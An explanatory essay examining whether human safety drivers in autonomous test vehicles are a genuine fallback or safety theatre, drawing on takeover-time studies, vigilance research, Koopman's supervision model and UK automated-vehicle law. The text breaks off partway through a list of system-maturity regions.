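# Is the human safety driver in an autonomous vehicle a real failsafe or safety theatre?

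## What is a safety driver, and what would make one a failsafe?

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of an autonomous test vehicle, watches the road and can take control. Unless the driver does so, the hardware and software of the automated driving system ("the system") steer, brake and accelerate the vehicle. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers in China for *Work with AI and Work for AI* and noted that most countries' rules for public-road testing require at least one human supervisor in each vehicle.

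People disagree about what that supervisor achieves. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel, and posters on the Straight Dope message board soon debated the driver's role in the thread *An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, AZ*. One pseudonymous poster could think of only two purposes for the driver, either to drive by hand after the system had hit a fault and asked for help, or to be "safety theater", a show of backup that would come too late in an emergency. Another thought the drivers were there partly for public perception and partly "to prevent gross and repeated errors", and only until such errors became very rare.

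None of these posters had special authority, but their answers point to different policies. If the driver's job is to respond to a call for help, the company should focus on the alarm. If the job is to catch obvious blunders, the company can remove the driver once blunders are rare, and the driver may be of little use even earlier. If the driver mainly reassures people, then everyone else on the road faces a risk that they think somebody is guarding against.

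### An ordinary shift

Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (2018) described how American companies used safety drivers that year. The drivers typically worked in pairs. One sat behind the wheel with fingers lightly cupped around it and a foot hovering over the pedals. The other sat alongside with a laptop, monitoring the car's computing system and annotating the drive. Companies usually limited each turn at the wheel to about two hours, and the two swapped jobs frequently. Training typically took at least a month and included time on a test track, where instructors deliberately introduced faults. For example, someone with a computer in the car might command a hard left to see how the trainee reacted.

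The Chinese drivers, interviewed in 2022, came from eight companies and described something similar. They worked alone or with engineers on board, typically for no more than an hour at a stretch. They intervened by braking, accelerating or turning the wheel. For 23 of the 26 drivers, this shut off the automation and left them driving. Engineers call any switch from automated to human control a disengagement, whether the system or the human starts it. The vehicle records each takeover, and the development team studies the records to find defects.

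A safety driver helps collect data as well as keep the car safe, and the two jobs can conflict. One driver told Chu and colleagues that the company wanted drivers to be "less sensitive to takeovers", because a driver who steps in at the first odd movement never learns what the car would have done. Another driver's manager insisted on the opposite. Axios reported that Argo AI, which was developing Ford's self-driving technology, also took the cautious side. Under its "no heroes" policy, drivers had to learn not to let the car get too close to trouble.

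The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, defines the role in *Safety driver* (2023) as a "person at the controls within an automated vehicle" who watches the driving environment, recognises challenging situations, spots departures from expected behaviour and stands ready to drive when needed. This person also keeps the vehicle within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. Most of the job is watching and judging. BSI's first version, from January 2020, did not mention the operational design domain or include the current version's closing phrase, which says the driver does all this "in accordance with the safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe, so a company that relies on a safety driver in its safety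 case needs some evidence that the driver can do the job. FAME's *Safety driver* (2025), part of a European taxonomy of automated-driving terms, lists BSI's current definition as the consensus.

### Similar jobs with different powers

Like a safety driver, the owner of a car with advanced driver assistance sits at the wheel and watches a computer drive. Three of the six levels on the engineers' standard scale of automation help explain the difference. According to *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, a Level 2 system handles both steering and speed, but the human remains fully responsible and has to monitor it throughout. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some conditions while the human stays available to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over within its operational design domain, because it can bring the car to a safe state itself.

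A Level 4 car needs a safety driver only while it is unfinished. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that outsiders can hardly tell an unfinished Level 4 car from a Level 2 car. In both, a person watches the automation and is supposed to step in when something goes wrong. The clearest difference is that the safety driver does this as a job. A legal recommendation reproduced in the UK government's *CAM 2025* paper describes a safety driver as someone who test drives such vehicles "as part of their employment". An employer can train people, limit their hours and check on them, but a carmaker can do little of this with its customers.

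A safety monitor is a company employee who watches the ride from outside the driver's seat, often from the passenger seat, and has fewer controls than a driver. In 2021, Pony.ai's monitors had a red button that could stop the car, according to Claims Journal's *Humans Emerge as Secret Weapon for Autonomous Vehicle Startups* (2021). Tesla also put monitors in the passenger seat of its Austin robotaxis in 2025. A stop button is much less useful when the car has already stopped across a lane of traffic than when it is about to run a red light.

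A remote operator is outside the vehicle and advises it or drives it over a data link. BSI's industry vocabulary, *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), defines remote driving to include watching the road to make immediate, safety-critical interventions, which it excludes from remote assistance. Someone who only suggests a route around a blocked street therefore cannot be expected to prevent a collision.

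### Why a person is a fallback

In engineering, a failsafe is a design that goes to a safe state by itself when something fails. The usual example is a train's air brakes. Air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so if the pipe bursts, the pressure drops and the brakes come on without anyone having to notice. An autonomous car can have a comparable failsafe for faults that the system can detect. If it detects that a sensor has failed, for example, it can pull over or stop to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state for a vehicle that cannot go on.

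With a safety driver, the default is the opposite. If the driver does nothing, the car carries on with whatever it was doing, so safety depends on a person noticing and then acting. Strictly speaking, this makes the driver a fallback, meaning whoever or whatever takes over driving when the system fails or reaches its limits. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, which is British guidance, aims to make safety drivers able to intervene well enough "to be relied upon as a safety mitigation", which is some way short of a guarantee.

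Another railway device, the dead man's handle, could bring a safety driver closer to being a failsafe. It stops the train when the driver lets go. Koopman recommends a camera-based version for Level 2 cars. If the driver stops paying attention, the car gives an alert, drives more cautiously and, if the driver doesn't respond, comes to a safe stop. In a test car, the same system would respond to a driver's lapse by putting the car in a safe state, without anyone else having to notice the lapse. It would not help if the driver was watching the road but misjudged what the car was about to do.

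### Where "safety theatre" comes from

The phrase "safety theatre" adapts "security theater", which the security technologist Bruce Schneier introduced in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. Popik's *Security Theater* reproduces the original passage, which describes countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". Schneier's usual example is the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Safety theatre, by extension, is a visible measure that makes people feel safer while doing little to reduce the risk.

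*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) argues that such measures can be worthwhile, and that the unarmed troops were probably justified because people were more afraid of flying than the facts warranted. Such measures do harm when people feel safer than they are. An idle person behind the wheel of a test car could therefore be harmless if the car drives well, since they calm a public that had little to fear, but dangerous if it drives badly, since pedestrians and passengers may take chances they would otherwise avoid.

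### Three accounts of what the driver does

One possibility is that the safety driver protects people by taking back control on request. When the system detects a fault, or that it is leaving its operational design domain, it issues a takeover request, an alert for the human to take control. If this is how safety drivers protect people, dangerous failures should nearly always come with a warning, and drivers should be able to resume driving in the time the warning leaves them. Experiments in which alerted people need longer than that would be strong evidence against this account, as would serious crashes after silent failures, which are errors that the system does not detect and so gives no warning of.

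The job descriptions suggest that this account is incomplete. Axios reported that drivers typically intervened when they thought a situation was tricky. In Chu and colleagues' interviews, Level 3 systems handed control to the driver when they met something too hard, but Level 4 systems went into a safe state and waited. At both levels, the driver's main job was to judge whether the car could cope and to take over before the danger arrived.

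That fits better with the idea that safety drivers catch frequent, obvious errors in an immature system. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, compares the safety driver to a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. If the comparison holds, humans should start most of the disengagements that matter, and safety drivers should be most useful when the car performs worst. Templeton accepts the second consequence in *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, where he says that once a car is down to one error every 100 miles, the work gets more boring and staying diligent gets harder.

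Two effects could be responsible. Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to spot rare events as a watching task goes on. Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system because it has been reliable so far. Both affect supervisability, which is how well a human can in practice catch and correct a given system's failures. Koopman (2019) warns that lower failure rates "are not necessarily better" for this reason. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a car needs rescuing every 100 miles and its driver misses one failure in 1,000, there is one unrescued failure per 100,000 miles. If the car improves to needing rescue every 10,000 miles, but its bored driver now misses one failure in ten, the rate stays the same. Whether real drivers get worse that steeply has to be measured. The gross-errors account would be wrong if drivers missed even common and obvious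 mistakes, or if removing them from an immature fleet left its crash rate unchanged. It would understate what drivers can do if they caught rare errors as reliably as common ones.

The remaining possibility is that the driver mainly reassures people. Companies would then keep drivers on board for as long as the public, regulators or business partners were nervous, largely regardless of how often the system failed, and removing the drivers would not change the number of crashes. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, provided a nearly pure example in 2025. It moved an observer from the back seat to the front while insisting that safe operation did not require this and that the observer would not operate the truck, according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025). But one such observer is weak evidence about people who do have a wheel and pedals. Good evidence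 that their takeovers had prevented a substantial number of crashes would show that they were not theatre, even if they also reassured the public.

One person can fit all of these descriptions in a single shift, so the dispute is mostly about how much each one applies. The balance probably changes as a system matures.

### What a working fallback needs

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out what a credible safety case for supervised road testing should include. As Koopman (2019) summarises the paper, the supervisor must be alert and able to respond in time, must manage failures adequately, and must face the kinds of failure that a human can supervise. Their list leaves the employer out. Adding the employer, and splitting the rest by what can go wrong, gives four conditions:

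1. The person notices the problem. An alert from the system may help, but with a silent failure the driver has to see from the car's behaviour, or from the road, that something is off.
2. The person has time to act. At 40 miles per hour a car covers about 18 metres every second. Koopman puts human response time at a fraction of a second in the best case and at tens of seconds for complex situations that need thought. Some failures, such as a sudden violent swerve, may leave even a professional too little time.
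3. The person has controls that can correct the problem. A wheel and pedals can deal with most things that a car does wrong, while a stop button covers only the cases in which stopping is safe.
4. The person has the authority to stop the car or the test. This means being free to take over early without trouble from an employer who wants cleaner data, and being able to keep a car off the road when it has shown the same fault all morning.

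The interviews give some reason to worry about drivers' authority to take over. Eight of the 26 drivers told Chu and colleagues that they would face punishment or dismissal over accidents, and some of the companies that could punish them also asked them to hold back from taking over. The drivers said they ignored this guidance in an emergency and relied on instinct. If so, the pressure probably matters most a few seconds earlier, when the situation does not yet look like an emergency and there is still plenty of time to brake.

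A rescue needs all four conditions, so their probabilities multiply. If each condition held in 95% of the failures in which the earlier ones held, the driver would rescue the vehicle in only about 81% of failures (0.95 to the fourth power).

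## Can a safety driver take over when the car asks for help?

A takeover request can prevent a crash only if it comes early enough for the safety driver to act. Most research on how long people need comes from driving simulators and concerns the owners of Level 3 cars, who may be reading or watching a film when the alert sounds. Safety drivers should need less time, because they are supposed to be watching the road already, with their hands near the wheel.

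### What happens in a handover

Suppose an autonomous car is approaching roadworks where the lane markings have disappeared. The system detects that it is about to leave its operational design domain and issues a takeover request, usually a sound or a light and sometimes a vibration. The car keeps driving, perhaps more slowly, while the safety driver looks up, assesses the situation, decides what to do, gets hands and feet to the controls, and steers or brakes. If the driver does nothing, the system should bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

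Researchers call the time between the alert and the point where the system can no longer handle the situation the "time budget". The takeover time is the part of that budget the driver uses before acting. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. It measures takeover time from the alert to the driver's first conscious input, which usually means turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Drivers touch the controls earlier than this, but that is a poor measure of readiness. Two studies cited in the review found that the time people take to get into position hardly changes with the situation, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex.

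Drivers need even longer to drive well again after taking over. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, a literature review by Banks, Shaw and Large, reports that they can take 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. At 45 mph, a car covers 700 to 800 metres in that time. The review also reports that most errors happen in the first few seconds after a handover. Drivers can be useful much sooner if they only have to brake in a straight line, but they may not be ready to swerve between lanes of traffic.

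The amount of notice also matters. A car nearing the end of its mapped area can give a minute's warning, but one that has just detected a stationary lorry can give only a few seconds. Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took over after 19.8 seconds on average, and Banks and colleagues give a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for unhurried handovers. These figures don't show that drivers need 20 seconds, because drivers in no hurry sensibly check their mirrors and adjust their seats first.

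### How long people take in an emergency

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest meta-analysis of this research. It combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which yielded 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The mean was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations, such as a collision less than eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent.

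Distracted people took longer to take over, but the delay depended on what they were doing. In experiments that compared otherwise similar conditions, holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average, while watching or reading hands-free added only 0.29 seconds. Much of the delay from a phone therefore seems to come from having to put it down. Having their eyes closed added 1.19 seconds, although this figure is based on five studies at most.

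Long automated stretches probably slow people too, because monotony causes fatigue. The pooled figures can't show by how much, because Zhang and colleagues left out both drowsiness and the length of the automated drive, which the original studies often didn't document. This makes the results hard to apply to a safety driver an hour into a shift.

Other findings favour safety drivers. People responded about one second faster on their second takeover, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Participants who were supposed to monitor the road also tended to respond faster than those who were free to do something else. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, the difference was about half a second (1.62 against 2.15 seconds) with the other conditions held constant.

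Data from real cars support the same conclusion. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from a 2019 analysis of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, whose individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average is less than half that of the mostly simulated studies. Many of the drivers were presumably professional test drivers who were already watching the road, so the real-car average is probably a better guide than the simulator average to how quickly an attentive safety driver takes over.

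Averages are still a poor basis for a safety case, since crashes come from the slowest responses. In one simulator experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers in dense traffic with no other task took 3.52 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about one driver in 44 would need more than 5.9 seconds. Real takeover times include more very slow responses than a bell curve would, so the true share is probably higher. Zhang and colleagues add that some people never responded and that the averages leave them out.

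Several of the pooled studies found that drivers under time pressure reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. In a 2013 experiment, Gold and colleagues gave people either five or seven seconds of warning before they reached a hazard. Those with five seconds acted sooner, after 2.10 seconds rather than 2.89, but the researchers still recommended at least seven.

### How early the alert has to come

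Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second, towards an obstacle that blocks its lane. The system alerts the driver but doesn't slow the car. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond, the car covers 50 metres before braking starts. Braking at 0.7 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, takes another 29 metres. The alert must therefore come about 80 metres before the obstacle, or 4.0 seconds away at 45 mph.

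The warning time needed is the driver's response time plus *v*/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the braking deceleration. At this speed the braking term is about 1.5 seconds, so most of the variation comes from the driver's response time.

| Response time | Where the figure comes from | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s | Average in manufacturers' cars (Liang and colleagues) | 23 m | 52 m | 2.6 s |
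| 2.50 s | Assumption in the example | 50 m | 80 m | 4.0 s |
| 2.72 s | Average of the pooled studies (Zhang and colleagues) | 55 m | 84 m | 4.2 s |
| 3.61 s | Average when holding a device (Zhang and colleagues) | 73 m | 102 m | 5.1 s |
| 5.90 s | A slow driver in dense traffic (calculated above) | 119 m | 148 m | 7.4 s |

If the alert comes 3 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle instead of 4, the driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond has only 10 metres left to brake and hits it at about 37 mph.

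These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that braking is the right response and that the driver realises this at once. Researchers who study how well drivers handle the whole manoeuvre recommend more time. The time budgets Liang and colleagues collected ranged from 5 to 15 seconds and left an average of 6 seconds after the driver's first input. At 45 mph, a car travels 174 metres during a typical takeover time of 2.65 seconds plus that buffer.

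The 6-second buffer deserves some suspicion, however. In eight of the ten studies behind it, the researchers recommended a time budget at least as long as the longest one they had tested. If drivers do better with 7 seconds than with 4, that doesn't show that 7 is enough or that 6 would be too few. There is better evidence that 4 or 5 seconds is often too little for a distracted person.

Designers cannot solve the problem by always sounding the alert very early, either. Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may take an early request for a false alarm because they look up and see nothing wrong. As a direction for research, they suggest that the system predict how long a particular driver will need and add a suitable margin. Such a system would need data on how takeover quality changes with extra warning, which nobody has yet measured.

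A few seconds' warning can be enough for an attentive, trained driver who only needs to brake. It's much less reliable when the driver has stopped paying attention or has to understand a complicated scene before acting. Planned handovers are easier because a slow response usually does little harm.

### Why not let the car stop itself?

In the stopping-distance example, a system that detects an obstacle 80 metres away at 45 mph could brake at once and stop in about 29 metres, plus the short distance the car travels while the system processes what it has detected. Asking a human to brake instead uses up most of the 80 metres. If the brakes work and the obstacle is straight ahead, automatic braking is plainly better than a takeover request.

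The case for a human driver is stronger when stopping is itself dangerous. If a car stops in the fast lane of a motorway, the traffic behind has to avoid it. A system that has lost a sensor may be unable to change lanes safely, but a person with a clear view could drive to the next exit.

In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, considered what a self-driving car should do if the human doesn't respond. A substantial minority of the people and organisations they consulted wanted every self-driving car to be able to stop outside a live lane. The Commissions rejected this as a fixed rule because some British motorways use every lane for traffic and have no hard shoulder, so the rule would hold the system to a higher standard than a human driver. They expected at least a controlled stop in the lane with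 the hazard lights flashing, and left regulators free to demand more.

The term "minimal risk condition" can be misleading. Engineers' standard definition covers both a car that has pulled off the road and one that has stopped where it was. Stopping in place may be the system's least bad option and still leave the passengers in danger.

International rules are moving towards making the car responsible for this last step. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, says the rules distinguish features that need a human fallback from those that don't. If a feature needs one, the system must check that the person is ready before handing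 over, and bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition" if nobody responds.

It is hard to say whether such stops are safer than late human takeovers, and the reporting rules may not help much. In an April 2026 comment on the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering body SAE pointed out that manufacturers would not have to report successful stops in unsafe places or conflicts with other traffic while the car was stopping. If the final rules kept that gap, a stop in the path of a lorry could be counted as a success.

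A test car can start slowing as it sounds the alert, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on a quick response from the driver. In the 45 mph example, braking gently at 0.2 g during the driver's 2.5-second response cuts the total stopping distance from 80 metres to 61. The driver can still cancel the stop if the lane behind is full of fast traffic.

The same reasoning suggests that takeover requests have a more modest role in Level 4 testing. A car that has stopped itself may still need the driver to get it moving again. This can prevent a traffic jam, and perhaps a rear-end collision, and the driver has much more than four seconds to do it.

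### What lawmakers expect of the person in the seat

The Law Commissions had to decide what a person can fairly be blamed for after a car has signalled that they may stop watching the road. They proposed a new legal role, the "user-in-charge", for someone who is in the car and in a position to take control while a self-driving feature is driving. The user-in-charge doesn't have to monitor the road but must be receptive to a "transition demand", the legal name for a takeover request. The Commissions explained the difference with SAE's example of a person who notices a fire alarm without having been monitoring it.

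The Law Commissions declined to say how long the person should get to take over because there was too little reliable evidence, and wanted each developer to justify its own figure in a safety case. They noted that the UN regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways, sets a minimum of 10 seconds. Some of those consulted doubted that even 10 seconds was enough to take over safely while the car was moving. At 45 mph, a car travels 201 metres in that time. The regulation has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), and at that speed the car travels 361 metres.

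Parliament adopted much of this scheme in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Where a car has to be able to issue a transition demand, the government must set requirements designed to ensure that:

- any lawful user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
- the transition period is long enough to prepare for taking control and then take it
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
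- the car gives a further alert when the period ends
- the car deals safely with a person who hasn't taken over by then.

The Act doesn't set the length of the transition period in seconds either. Under its *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), a user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. That immunity ends with the transition period, even if the person is still asleep. After that, the person remains immune only for offences that result from the car breaching the requirement to deal safely with an unanswered demand. According to an annotated copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the section that defines the user-in-charge did not come into force when the Act received Royal Assent.

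The Commissions also argued that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe enough when the user-in-charge responds to nothing except a clear and timely demand to take over. They had "grave reservations" about rules that expect more. Under SAE's description of Level 3, the human should notice a tyre blow-out without any alert. German law requires drivers to take over when "obvious circumstances" call for it, and French law requires them to respond to emergency vehicles. Even attentive drivers often handle a blow-out badly, and someone watching a film may not notice a road sign at all. The Commissions also feared that lists of events people must respond to without an alert would reflect what the system can't do rather than what a distracted person can.

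A safety driver's job is to monitor the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention", and under the Act, a car monitored this way is not travelling autonomously. The person who waits for the car to ask for help is a user-in-charge. Relying on one makes sense only once someone has shown that the car will ask whenever it needs to.

Nobody can yet show that a safety driver will be able to take over when an unfinished test car needs help. The car may alert the driver too late, as in Tempe, where the Uber car's alert came just before the impact. It may also fail without alerting the driver at all, in which case fast reactions to alerts don't help.

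## Can a safety driver catch errors the car does not notice?

When a car doesn't detect its own error, the safety driver can catch it only by watching the road and the car's behaviour. Koopman (2018), in slides for a NASA workshop, divides the job into knowing how the car normally behaves, detecting abnormal behaviour, and reacting in time to recover. The gross-errors account holds that drivers can do this because the errors that matter are common and easy to see. Eighty years of research on watching tasks gives that account some support. But the research also suggests that people get worse at detecting errors as errors become rarer, and test programmes aim to make them rarer.

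### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it with a simulated display called the Clock Test, in which a pointer moved round a dial in single steps and participants had to spot the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session.

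Many later experiments found the same vigilance decrement in other tasks. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Limiting safety drivers to an hour or two at the wheel may reduce tiredness, but most of that time still comes after the decline has set in.

People detect targets more reliably and faster when the targets are frequent. They also do better when signals are strong and last longer, although extra duration stops helping at about four seconds. These findings are probably the best laboratory evidence for the gross-errors account, since a car that wanders out of its lane every few minutes gives a frequent, strong and lasting signal. *Underload on the Road*, which applies the same research to partly automated cars, also links rare targets to a larger decline.

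In many of the experiments, the decline came from a growing reluctance to report targets rather than a loss of alertness, perhaps because people had learned how rare targets were. They could still tell targets from non-targets as well as before. A safety driver who became similarly reluctant would assume nothing was wrong when the car braked a little late. Managers who discourage early takeovers add to this reluctance.

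The laboratory results don't all agree. When Adams and his associates had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, performance declined little or not at all, though participants missed signals throughout. Jerison used only three displays and found that performance declined from the first signal. Traffic is more varied than a clock face, so it isn't clear from these studies alone how much a safety driver's attention would suffer.

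### Trusting a machine that usually works

Unlike a radar operator, a safety driver watches a machine that does its own job, usually well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about this situation in process industries such as power generation, where designers automate everything they can and leave a human to check the result. Bainbridge argues that the operator will not monitor the automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

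Bainbridge overstated Mackworth's results in concluding that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it instead. If accuracy falls by 10%, people still catch most of what they caught before. Relying on an alarm also means that somebody has to notice when it isn't working, and in an autonomous car that person is the safety driver.

Bainbridge points out that sudden, catastrophic failures are relatively easy to identify, while automation can "camouflage" a gradual failure by correcting for it until it no longer can. A car with a dragging brake might steer slightly against the pull for miles before the driver noticed. Bainbridge therefore recommends that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

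The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied how people become complacent when a machine has been reliable. In some of these experiments, people worked with automation that ran perfectly for a while, then responded very poorly the first time it failed. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) call this a first-failure effect in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They also cite a 2013 meta-analysis of 18 studies, covering process control, aviation and similar work, which found that more automation improved routine performance, but operators lost track of the situation and struggled to recover when something went wrong.

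First failures are a problem for the gross-errors account. An error has to happen once before it can be repeated, and the driver may perform worst that first time.

### Missing hazards from the driver's seat

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the vigilance decrement appears in automated driving. Participants watched for road hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. Their detection of hazards fell steeply over the drive, and their reactions slowed. They also found the task demanding and stressful.

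The same team repeated the experiment with 60 drivers, mostly students, with an average age of about 20. The simulated car drove itself at 60 mph through fog, passing another car at a junction every two or four seconds. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and participants had to press a button when they saw one. Detection dropped mainly between the first ten minutes and the second, then stayed roughly level. The overall decline was as much as 21%, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019). In Rice University's *Warning* (2019), Greenlee concluded that drivers of automated cars have to stay alert and that "this research clearly shows that is not happening".

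Hazards in this follow-up appeared every 38 seconds on average in the faster condition and every 75 seconds in the slower one, so frequent errors don't guarantee that the person watching will stay alert. But these errors were subtle. Each car was visible for about a third of a second, and the difference between a safe car and a dangerous one was roughly the length of a forearm. The participants also couldn't brake or steer, and nothing happened if they missed a hazard.

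Greenlee's team found that people did worse when the cars came faster or appeared on an unpredictable side, which suggests that monitoring wears people out because it is hard work. Other researchers blame boredom, which would call for giving drivers more to do rather than less.

### Watching the obstacle and hitting it anyway

A driver can also see the danger clearly and still not act. Victor and colleagues ran three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked as test drivers or on automated driving. The car steered itself and followed a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). After half an hour of nearly flawless automated driving, the lead car swerved to reveal an inflatable dummy car or a full garbage bag in the lane. Participants then had about three seconds before reaching the object, though they could also have seen it briefly from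 a bend 14 seconds away.

In the first experiment, 30 people got only brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked by itself for the obstacle. Only one of them took hold of the wheel and steered before the car braked. During the drive, 11 looked away or shut their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The remaining 76 people received reminders whenever they stopped paying attention, and their cars did not brake for the obstacle. The reminders got people to watch the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still crashed.

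Sixty of those 76 had taken a half-hour class, usually some days beforehand, where they learned that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer. Sixteen of the 60 crashed. Requiring them to hold the wheel made no clear difference, since 9 of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't have to.

Most of those who crashed said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it wasn't going to act. They rated their trust at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. One said, "I thought that the car would brake or stop, thus I did not act." Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers have to understand that they need to act, and that looking at the danger isn't enough.

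Watching the road still helped, though. In the last experiment, about 38% of those who crashed had glanced away in the final five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. And 72% of the participants did avoid the target. The participants also knew they were in a study, with a backup safety driver on board and no other traffic, and some thought hitting the target would probably have been harmless.

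A smaller result bears most directly on the gross-errors account. Halfway through one of the experiments, the car slowly drifted into the lane to its left and, if the driver did nothing, stayed there for between 8 and 18 seconds. This was a gross error, and the driver had plenty of time to correct it, yet 6 of the 16 participants didn't intervene. With so few people, the true proportion who wouldn't intervene could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 61%, and a professional who had driven the car for months would presumably do better. Experiencing the drift doesn't seem to have prepared people for a different failure, since 5 of the same 16 ran into the garbage bag fifteen minutes later.

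### Silent failures in recent simulators

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 48 drivers a better chance than most of catching silent failures. All of them were familiar with driver-assistance systems and practised on one silent failure before the experiment. They then faced six more in a single drive through a simulated town. The hazard was in plain view in three of these, such as roadworks ahead, and hidden at first in the other three, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Three-quarters of the drivers also had a windscreen display that showed what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both.

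The drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events for which the paper gives outcomes, or about one in seven. Darkness and hidden hazards made the biggest difference. In the statistical model, the odds of taking over were about 15 times higher by day than at night, and about nine times higher when the hazard was visible from the start than when it was not. Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 32 failures to take over.

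The true miss rate was probably higher than one in seven. Wang and colleagues paused the simulator as soon as a driver pressed the brake or turned the wheel far enough, and counted this as a success without checking whether the car would have stopped in time. On average, drivers had 1.1 seconds left when they took over. A car travelling at 30 mph must start braking hard about one second before it would reach a stationary obstacle to stop in time. At that speed, the average takeover would have been barely early enough, and many came later.

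George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied how the driver and the car share the steering. They told 24 people that the automation was unfinished and might cause collisions, much as an employer would tell a new safety driver. The participants then made eight automated trips of under two minutes each, overtaking slower traffic on a country road. On every trip, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

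In one mode, the human and the automation both applied force to the wheel continuously. In the other, the automation steered alone until the human turned the wheel firmly enough to take over. When people shared the steering, they reacted considerably faster and stayed further from a collision. Part of the difference in reaction times may come from the measurement, because the researchers used a different signal in each mode to mark the start of the reaction. Still, the Chinese safety drivers' cars worked more like the slower mode, since taking over usually switched off the automation.

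*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes a simulator experiment in which people responded to hazards later, and came closer to a collision, when they were supervising the car than when they were driving by hand. When driving themselves, most of them dealt with hazards in advance. A safety driver may therefore fail to avoid a crash that they would have avoided if they had been driving.

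These experiments could all be misleading about professional safety drivers, in either direction. Visual Expert, a site on human factors, relays the criticism that sessions are short and that people are more careful when they know they are being tested. The same people might do much worse over many hours of real driving. But most participants were also new to the job and faced several failures in one session, or an especially bad one. A safety driver has training and weeks of experience with how one car behaves, and risks injury by missing a failure. The experiments are better evidence of which errors people find hard to catch than of how many a trained driver would miss.

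### What happens as the system improves

Koopman and Osyk treat the car and its supervisor as a single system. If the car fails *f* times per mile and the driver doesn't correct a share *p* of those failures, the system has *f* × *p* uncorrected failures per mile. The driver can fail by reacting too late or by doing the wrong thing. Importantly, *p* rises as *f* falls in their model.

Koopman and Osyk distinguish five regions, which a system passes through as it matures:

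1. The system fails dangerously all the time, for example by trying to leave the road every few seconds. The driver should stop the test, and such a car should never have been on a public road.
2. It fails fairly often but works most of the time. Drivers stay attentive because they expect another failure within seconds or minutes. The main risks are that they choose or carry out the wrong response, or eventually tire.
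3. It fails infrequently. Drivers may lose focus and respond late or badly, but the failures are still common enough to be dangerous. This is the "valley of degraded supervision".
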